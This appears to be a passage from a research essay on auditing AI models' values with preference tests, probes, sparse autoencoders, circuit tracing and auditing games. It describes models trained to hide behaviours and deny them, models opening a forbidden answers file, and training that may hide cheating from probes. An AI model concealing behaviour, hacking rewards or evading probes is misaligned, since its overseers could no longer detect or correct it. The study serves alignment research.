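Whether coherence grows with capability seems to depend on the test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 other outcomes. A consistent chooser should pick a better version over a given alternative at least as often as a worse one. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version series met this standard, although the models picked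 the better of two versions about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. The test is severe because one reversed step fails a whole series, and in most series the models did pick the versions more often overall as they improved. Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning before answering.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that coherence did rise with capability. A common complaint about this research is that it records stated preferences, which often differ from behaviour (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). To address this, they had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one it picked. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to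 the person asking. Their finding on coherence and that of Ajayi and colleagues can both be right, because contradictions show up most easily between close variants of one outcome, and a set of unrelated tasks contains few of those.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted values motivate a model to do anything. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the entry with the high-ranked prize 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models had room to improve, because entries written after a direct appeal for good work won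 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without one. The models also wrote worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. So some outcomes did affect the quality of their work, but the fitted rankings did not predict it. The rankings may still predict behaviour other than writing quality.

Part of the good fit results from the method itself. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a network choosing by a single token already follows a standard economic model of choice. If its internal scores for two options are a and b, it picks the first with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), and one can always call those scores utilities. But an outcome's score may change with the alternatives, the labels or the surrounding task. An auditor who relies on choices therefore has to vary everything that shouldn't matter and see what stays the same.

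### A representation that drives the choices

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the networks. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, to predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced. In larger networks, the probes came close to the accuracy of the ordinary fit.

The probes show that the activations contain enough information to predict the ranking, but the network may not use that information. For example, a probe could predict the ranking from activations that encode how many people die in each outcome, even if the network didn't use those activations to choose. To show that the activations affect the choices, an auditor has to change the activations and check whether the choices change as the supposed value predicts, as in the experiment that brought out a liking for owls.

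An auditor could also mistake B's representation of somebody else's values for B's own values, since B needs a good model of what A wants to bargain with A or cheat it. A network may also contain an evaluation that it doesn't act on, as happened with the critics in the CoinRun agents. An auditor who searches for one clear representation will miss a value that consists of many small habits spread across the network.

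*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) draws a useful distinction about beliefs. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue and be lying. It may now believe the sky is green. Or it may have learned only a conditioned response, producing the sentence when the subject comes up without believing it.

An internalised belief also affects tasks that the training did not cover. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of them to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The researchers also surveyed seven existing families of test models, which other teams had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they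 were supposed to be lying about.

The same check helps distinguish a value from a trained answer. Suppose B's developer trained it to say it would leave A's share alone. If this is a conditioned response, B will say so when A asks but draft contracts and choose building sites as if A's share did not matter. If B has internalised the value, it will affect that work too. An auditor can't distinguish these cases just by asking B the question.

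### A character that prompts and training can change

A language model learns from text by many people and can continue a text in the manner of many of them. Post-training makes one character, usually a helpful assistant, the default. On the persona view, values belong to the character and not to the network as a whole. The effect of training on insecure code, described in the previous section, fits this view well, since a single change of character would explain bad answers on many unrelated subjects.

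Ajayi and colleagues cite research, including *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen and colleagues, that describes personas as more than a mask because they correspond to stable internal representations. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations associated with a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. To find one, the researchers have a model answer the same questions under instructions that bring out the trait and under instructions that suppress it. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. An auditor can also measure how far the activations lie in that direction to notice when a conversation or a round of training is changing the model's character.

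An auditor has to name a trait before building a persona vector for it, so a trait that nobody thought of will go unmeasured. Measurements taken during ordinary conversation are also weak evidence about a character that appears only under a particular prompt. Even a modest change of prompt can shift a model's preferences. Khan and colleagues asked models to take the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach and rate job applicants' cover letters, and the role alone changed how much the models favoured letters with a long-term outlook.

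### What the system would endorse after reflection

People sometimes reject their own desires on reflection, and one might say that their real values are the ones they would keep. To apply this test to a network, an auditor would give it time, facts and opposing arguments, and see which judgments it settles on.

Experiments that let a model reason before it answers are a very modest version of this. In tests by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning raised the share of consistent series from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent for GLM-4.5. Reasoning changes what these models choose, but it doesn't always make them more consistent, and a more consistent model may still have values that A abhors.

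The result may also depend on how B reflects. B could end up with different values depending on whether it first hears the case for wild nature or the case about animal suffering, and neither order is obviously right. An auditor who looks only at B's final values will also miss what B does before it reaches them.

### Where the four definitions disagree

The same weights can make different choices under different system prompts. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to act as various American politicians and fitted utilities to its choices in each role. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. If values are patterns of choice, or belong to personas, these weights have several sets of values and the prompt selects one. If values are internal causes, the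 network contains the mechanisms for all of them. Asking what the model would endorse after reflection doesn't settle which values it has either, because the simulated Sanders and Trump would start reflecting from different views.

A model playing a villain may only be acting, without holding the villain's values, if something stays the same across its roles, such as a refusal to do real harm that overrides the part. An auditor can test for this. If nothing stays the same, A has to deal with whichever character is running, because that character will decide how to spend B's share.

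Two networks can also give the same output for every input but differ inside. In a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂σ(W₁x), W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights and σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way changes only the order in which the network adds up terms, so every output stays the same. With 64 hidden units there are 64! orderings, or about 10⁸⁹, and unless some units are identical, each gives a different weight file for the same function. It would be absurd to say that these networks have different values, so a value can't consist of certain numbers at certain places in the file. An auditor who has found where one network represents a value would have to search again in the reordered copy.

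Two networks with identical outputs can still learn differently. Let the output be a·b·x, with a and b as the weights. The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both return x. A gradient step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so for a small step the product a·b changes in proportion to a² + b². That is 2 for the first setting and 4.25 for the second, so the same training example changes the second network's product about twice as much. A can ignore this difference if B will never learn anything more. But if B will keep learning, two agents that behave identically today can behave differently later, and A can't foresee this from their current choices.

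Every definition of a value is hard to apply to an agent that will change as it learns or reflects. B's present choices, representations and persona describe it as it is now, but A has to live with it for years. A might hope that B would protect its own present values from change. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank futures in which one of the models' own preferences had flipped, and larger models tended to rank such a future lower the stronger the original preference was. But these were answers about imagined futures, and the researchers do not conclude that present models actively resist having their values changed.

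Defining values by reflection seems to suit this case best, because it accounts for how B's values might develop. But if B spends half its share before it finishes reflecting, its present values determine how it spends that half. Experience or retraining may also lead B to values that it would not endorse now.

### Weights alone, or the whole system

In the formula y = f(x; θ), the system prompt, stored memory and tool results all enter through the input x. Let c denote this context, and V(θ, c) the values the system shows in it. An audit of B as it runs today examines V(θ, c) for a single c, while an audit of the weights alone would have to cover every possible c.

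A single context is too narrow if B can leave it. Changing the system prompt nearly eliminated the student model's liking for wolves. Leaving out the prompt does not solve this, because a bare question is also a context. Trhlik and colleagues found that their setting without a task differed from the others more than any setting except Reddit. An agent with a memory adds to its own context as it works, so B could unintentionally drift away from the context that A audited. Tools also matter, because a disposition that is harmless in a chat window may be harmful in an agent that can move money.

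Judging a network's values by its behaviour in every possible context is too broad a test, because a capable language model can play a villain if someone instructs it well enough. An auditor who rejected any network that behaves unacceptably under some prompt would probably reject nearly all of them, including those with acceptable values.

It therefore makes sense for A to audit B's weights together with its prompt, memory and tools, over the range of contexts B could encounter after the audit. The width of that range depends on who controls the context. It may be narrow if A and B agree on a prompt that neither can change. If B writes its own instructions, the range is very wide, and A needs to know much more about the weights.

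In an audit, a value is a disposition of the whole system to promote, protect or avoid some kind of outcome. It has to hold across the relevant range of contexts, including tasks B was never trained or tested on, and it has to affect what B does as well as what it says. Choices are evidence of a value, and an internal cause is stronger evidence if an auditor can find one. Personas count to the extent that B could come to run them, and reflection counts to the extent that it will change B while B can still act. Values can conflict and come in degrees, so B need not have a utility function. If B consistently says that it would leave A's share alone but builds on it whenever that is convenient, it does not value leaving A's share alone.

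## What interpretability can read from weights and activations

An auditor looking for the cause of a value inside B can examine B's weights and activations. Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons processes the result. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple function to it to get the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the stream for later layers to use.

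### Linear probes

A linear probe checks whether a network's activations contain one chosen piece of information. To build a probe for deception, an auditor collects texts that involve deception and texts that don't, runs the network on all of them, and records the activations h at one layer. A computer then searches for weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 on the deceptive texts and close to 0 on the others. For any later text, the probe gives a number between 0 and 1.

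Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler version. Suppose a network has three neurons and its average activations on texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). The auditor treats this as the cat direction and scores a new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching entry and adding the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.665 and activations of (0, 0.9, 0.1) score 0.035, so the first text is much more likely to be about cats.

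Probes take little compute to run. Anthropic already uses them to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, as Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

But a probe is a small trained model, and it can go wrong in the same way as the CoinRun agents. If every deceptive text in the collection also involves money, a probe that detects money will fit the examples perfectly. The auditor also needs labelled examples. A can easily collect stories about deception, but to build a probe that detects B planning to cheat A, it would ideally have recordings of B doing so. Like persona vectors, probes also miss any trait that nobody thought to name.

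### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

To list everything B represents, A could go through B's neurons one at a time and note what activates each. Researchers tried this on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Two neurons, for example, can hold three concepts:

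| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forests | 1 | 0 |
| Rivers | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Roads | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's row, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If a text is only about forests, the activations are (1, 0), and forests read 1 while the other two concepts read 0. If the text is about forests and rivers, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Neither neuron represents a single concept. The first, for example, is positive for forests and negative for both rivers and roads.

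Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that the concepts may just not line up with individual neurons. If two neurons represent forests as (0.7, 0.7) and rivers as (0.7, −0.7), each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons and the two concepts don't interfere.

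A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate concepts. Researchers train it on activations h that they recorded at one place in the model:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The list f is usually much longer than h, and each entry is a feature that may correspond to a concept. The first term of the loss L is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations ĥ are from the real ones. The second term penalises active features, so that the autoencoder uses only a few of them to rebuild each set of activations. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2023 this method split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024)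 found that autoencoders also split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

The penalty makes the autoencoder understate every concept and leave out weak ones. Suppose a concept is present with strength s and a single feature with activation f could represent it. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. The autoencoder also tends to miss rare concepts, because training averages the loss over all the recorded tokens. Leaving out a concept of strength 1 that appears in one token out of ten million adds only a ten-millionth to the average. A plan against A that B represents weakly or rarely could easily be missing from the list.

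Bushnaq (2024) reports in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a language model's activations at one layer were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying how features interact requires doing this at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

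Astral Codex Ten recounts that enthusiasm for autoencoders had faded by 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" could activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as lie detection, autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods. The usual summary scores can also mislead, because an autoencoder can score well on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

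### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain how the network uses them. Circuit tracing tries to show, for one prompt, how some features activate others and eventually produce the answer. In the version that Anthropic introduced in 2025, researchers go through five steps:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that uses sparse features to reproduce what each block of neurons adds to the residual stream.
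2. They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active.
3. For each pair of active features, they compute how much the earlier one contributed to the later one.
4. They drop the small contributions and group similar features, until the remaining graph is small enough for a person to read.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

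TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes one of the first results. Researchers gave Claude a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it added a line that ended in "rabbit". Candidate rhymes were already active at the break between the lines, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. So the method can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, which is close to what A wants from an audit of B.

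However, the graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation. Anything the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an error term that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and ignored another. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

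The substitute network can also be very large. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes repeating the method on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using 589,824 features. That is 16 features for each of the model's 36,864 neurons.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through a model's own neurons. They found that the neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder features.

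### Models that describe activations in words

An auditor can also train a second language model to explain B's activations. Researchers call one kind of explainer an activation oracle. The auditor runs B on a text and copies its activations at one layer. The oracle, often a copy of B with extra training, receives those numbers in place of some of the words in its prompt, along with a question such as "Is the speaker hiding something?" It answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers train it on many cases where they already know the right answer.

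The oracle saves the auditor from building a new probe for every question. But it is a language model, so it can produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it. Activations usually reveal what a text is about, and the oracle could guess from the subject alone what a typical model would be planning. An auditor can test for such guessing by swapping in activations from an unrelated text and seeing whether the answer changes.

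Answers about B's values are harder to check, because the training cases come from models whose secrets the researchers knew. An oracle that does well on those cases may do worse on a kind of secret that nobody has trained into a model. If the oracle started as a copy of B, it may also share whatever A is worried about in B.

### Reading the weights directly

In the two-weight model of section 2, the agent's reliance on colour could be read from the weights alone. Something similar is possible in the first layer of a language model, where multiplying a neuron's input weights by the numbers that represent a word gives the word's direct effect on that neuron. This is much harder in deeper layers, because each neuron's input mixes everything that earlier layers have added.

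Attention adds a further difficulty. A head gives each earlier token a score s and then weights token j by

e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

The denominator of the attention softmax is a sum over all the tokens the head can draw on, so the effect of one word depends on all the others. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) avoids this problem for one class of heads in GPT-2 Small. These heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what the words are, so the denominator stays close to its average for a given kind of text. The researchers measured it on a sample text and then treated it as a constant, which reduced the combined effect of these heads to a sum over the surrounding words, with terms they could calculate from the weights. They used this method to find a first-layer neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

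Once the researchers had their sample text, they could search the weights instead of running the network on thousands of examples to find one that activated the right neuron. But this worked for certain heads and first-layer neurons in a small, old model, which falls far short of reading B's intentions towards A.

Most of the other methods start from activations on inputs that somebody chose. A probe reading, a circuit graph or an oracle's answer describes B in one situation. An autoencoder's list of features draws on many texts, but it contains only what occurred often enough in them. Goodfire's features for GPT-2 Small, for instance, came from 100 million tokens of web text. If B would turn against A only after the two had divided their resources, A would need a good imitation of that situation to produce the relevant activations for any of these methods to analyze.

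### The dispute over how readable neurons are

A description of what every neuron does would come closer to covering the whole network. Most researchers had given up on producing one because of superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too early. He had helped make the original case for superposition.

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Earlier researchers had looked for a property that cats and cars share and found none. A neuron for sleekness, for example, should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but according to *What are polysemantic neurons*, tests of this kind turned up only cats and cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and that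 round shapes inhibit it. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, the things that share a neuron are unrelated, so an auditor who knows one can infer almost nothing about the rest. If Cammarata is right, an auditor can follow the connections between the meanings.

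His evidence is strong for image models. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, but at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things.

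The figures for language models are harder to compare:

| Year and model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-2 XL | neurons whose activations a short explanation predicted fairly well | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| 2026, GPT-2 XL | neurons with one main meaning | about 70% of 500 |
| 2026, Qwen3-32B | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. The Hindustan Times reported the 70 per cent figure. The 2023 figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 explanations passed the test of capturing more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation.

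That is a much stricter test than having one main meaning, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the change as a like-for-like jump. With 500 neurons, chance would move the 70 per cent figure by only about 4 points either way, so the definition matters far more than the sample size. Cammarata says the share depends on how one treats weak activations. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could be counted as one meaning or several.

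Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's judgments in such cases are too generous, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

A good way to settle this is to test predictions based on each description, because a clever enough person can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a more recent model in the same family. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

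The other tests were harder than the contrast with random text. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Filling in activations that the judge had guessed from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron fired strongly. The researchers could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would help A study a neuron that ordinary text hardly ever activates.

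Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest, though some are polysemantic. They also found that the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

That result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai later measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many. Larger models may have clearer neurons, but an auditor would still have to explain more of them for each token.

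A loss figure also gives little information about which abilities or dispositions depend on the weak activations. Bushnaq had made this point about autoencoders, which might miss half or even 90 per cent of a network's features and raise the loss only slightly. If B's hostility to A does not affect how B predicts ordinary text, deleting it would hardly change the loss.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellows programme at Anthropic, independently of Goodfire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds the name "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the man who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would see nothing in common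 between them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

The work since October supports Cammarata's claim that strong activations of individual neurons usually make sense. None of it addresses Nanda's other objection, which matters more to A. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His example is a neuron that recognises pointed objects but also forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and plans could involve far more than two neurons.

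Cammarata has a partial reply. Neurons are linked through known weights, so what an auditor learns about one neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He argues, in passages that thezvi quotes, that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about most. If so, A would do better to map all of B than to search for its values alone. However, he calls the most optimistic form of this view highly speculative, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent of poles. In Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons, that would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

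The worry predates the essay. In a discussion of *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, a commenter feared that researchers would learn to give plausible explanations of 95 per cent of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5 per cent. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes that Chris Olah, who led that early work, has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter". Explaining 95 per cent would be a triumph for a scientist studying how networks work, but A has to consider whether the remaining 5 per cent could determine how B treats it.

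### From a feature to a value

Suppose A finds a feature in B that is active on texts about deception. When the feature is active, B might be reading a spy novel or noticing that somebody has lied to it. An honest agent also needs the concept of deception to avoid deceiving people. Even if the feature is active while B is deceiving someone, A would still have to find out what B hopes to gain, because deception is usually a means to some other end.

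To learn whether the feature affects B's behaviour, A has to intervene. One way is steering, in which A adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations, as with a persona vector, so that h becomes h + αv. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude then brought up the bridge in its answers however irrelevant it was, as TIME describes. The experiment showed that the feature could change what Claude wrote, but not that Claude had cared about the bridge beforehand. A large enough α may also produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

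Ablation removes the feature instead. If v has length 1, ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. If B then stops deceiving people, it was probably relying on the feature.

Both results of an ablation need careful interpretation, however. If the deception continues, B may be producing it in another way. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, and a value may be spread across just as many. If the deception stops, the auditor may have removed an ability but not the motive. An agent that can no longer represent building sites will stop building on A's share, even if it still wants to. The auditor therefore has to check that B can still plan and build elsewhere, and that removing an unrelated feature doesn't have the same effect.

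Suppose instead that the auditor has found a feature that seems to make B favour wild nature. If it does, strengthening the feature should lead B to choose wilder options when it drafts contracts, picks sites and divides a budget. Weakening it should do the opposite, and neither change should affect B's skill at these tasks. Even if all three tasks show this pattern, they would establish causation only for the contexts the auditor tested and the persona running at the time.

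A value may also have no single feature. thezvi quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. If concepts in large models are this narrow, B's attitude to wild nature could depend on thousands of them. Cammarata regards even "deception" as a first approximation, because the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that matters for safety. A would then have to understand how those parts work together. In 2024, Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, listed among the open problems how to understand a very large model as a whole, even if researchers can break it into understandable pieces.

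### Rewarding a network through its internal signals

Developers can also use these readings to change a model. In November 2026, Goodfire published a paper on training models with rewards that depend partly on their activations. In the main experiment, as Booth describes it, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. When the researchers used a probe for cheating to reduce the reward, the models almost never opened it.

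The researchers then gave both kinds of model chess problems. A model that had not been penalised for cheating at maths looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for one that had. This is evidence that the training affected more than how the model handled maths files. It is also a stronger test of a probe than a good score on labelled texts, because the probe's reading led to a change in behaviour on a different kind of task. The researchers also used the method to make a model less sycophantic. So far they have tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems.

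The method is controversial because training a network against a reading method may make that method unreliable. The penalty can push the pattern for cheating into a form the probe no longer detects, while the cheating continues. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the paper, told Booth that recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again in their experiments, and that where this failed, more sophisticated statistical tools could pick up combinations of signals the simpler probe had missed. Goodfire's researchers knew which probe they had trained against and could recalibrate it on examples of cheating, whereas A may not know which probes, if any, B's developer used in training.

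## How well audits find values planted in test models

A could more easily trust a reading of B if it knew how often such readings are right. Nobody knows the right answer for a model that picked up its values in ordinary training, so researchers plant a disposition in a test model and check whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it.

### The auditing game

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an essay giving its author's understanding of Olah's thinking, describes an early form of this test, which Olah's team, then at OpenAI, used to measure its own progress. One researcher alters an image classifier, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. Olah wanted methods that catch a problem every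 time rather than by luck. He hoped that methods which worked against a human opponent would also catch problems that nobody had planted. According to the essay, such checks should help as long as the AI is not trying to deceive the tools, which A cannot assume of B.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams audit a language model. The researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from its reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. The teams did not know what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

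Researchers call these test models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful teams had several techniques available, and that inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder was one that led to the objective. The result was encouraging, but it came from one model with one objective, and a different outcome for a single team would have moved the success rate by 25 points. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Human teams also can't replay a game once they know the answer, so games like these produce very few results.

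### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they can rerun from scratch as often as they like. As targets, they used copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the subject or the person. For example, one model leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else.

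The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests that had revealed the behaviour in PRISM-4. These models then behaved as the documents said PRISM-4 did.

At this stage, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. To stop this, the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and had another model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and made the models more secretive. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

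The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could set a target's system prompt and chat with it, and in most configurations it had one more tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to give 10 guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if a language model judge, given the answer, found it among the 10. The agent made 16 attempts on each target in each of 13 configurations, more than 11,000 in all.

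| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of earlier tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. The first, text completion, has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, where it may not keep up the concealment it learned as an assistant. The second has it write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third has it begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen. A helper model wrote and ran many different prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, success rates with the same tools were 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, no better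 than with chat alone.

The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two forms of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34 per cent. On the KTO models, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

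The way the researchers had planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. On models trained on documents, the best black-box tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs with the milder concealment and 82.6 per cent with KTO. These models had learned the behaviour from raw text, so it makes sense that having them complete raw text brought it out. The hardest targets were models trained on both conversations and KTO. Success on these averaged 22.2 per cent across tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

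Success rates also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found another model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised the latter to 8 runs, an activation oracle to 14, and each of two black-box tools to 15.

The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers is the closest to A's problem, since it treats one party differently from the rest. No white-box tool helped the agent find this favouritism. But when the agent had the model write user messages, some were from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

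### When the agent had evidence and still failed

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

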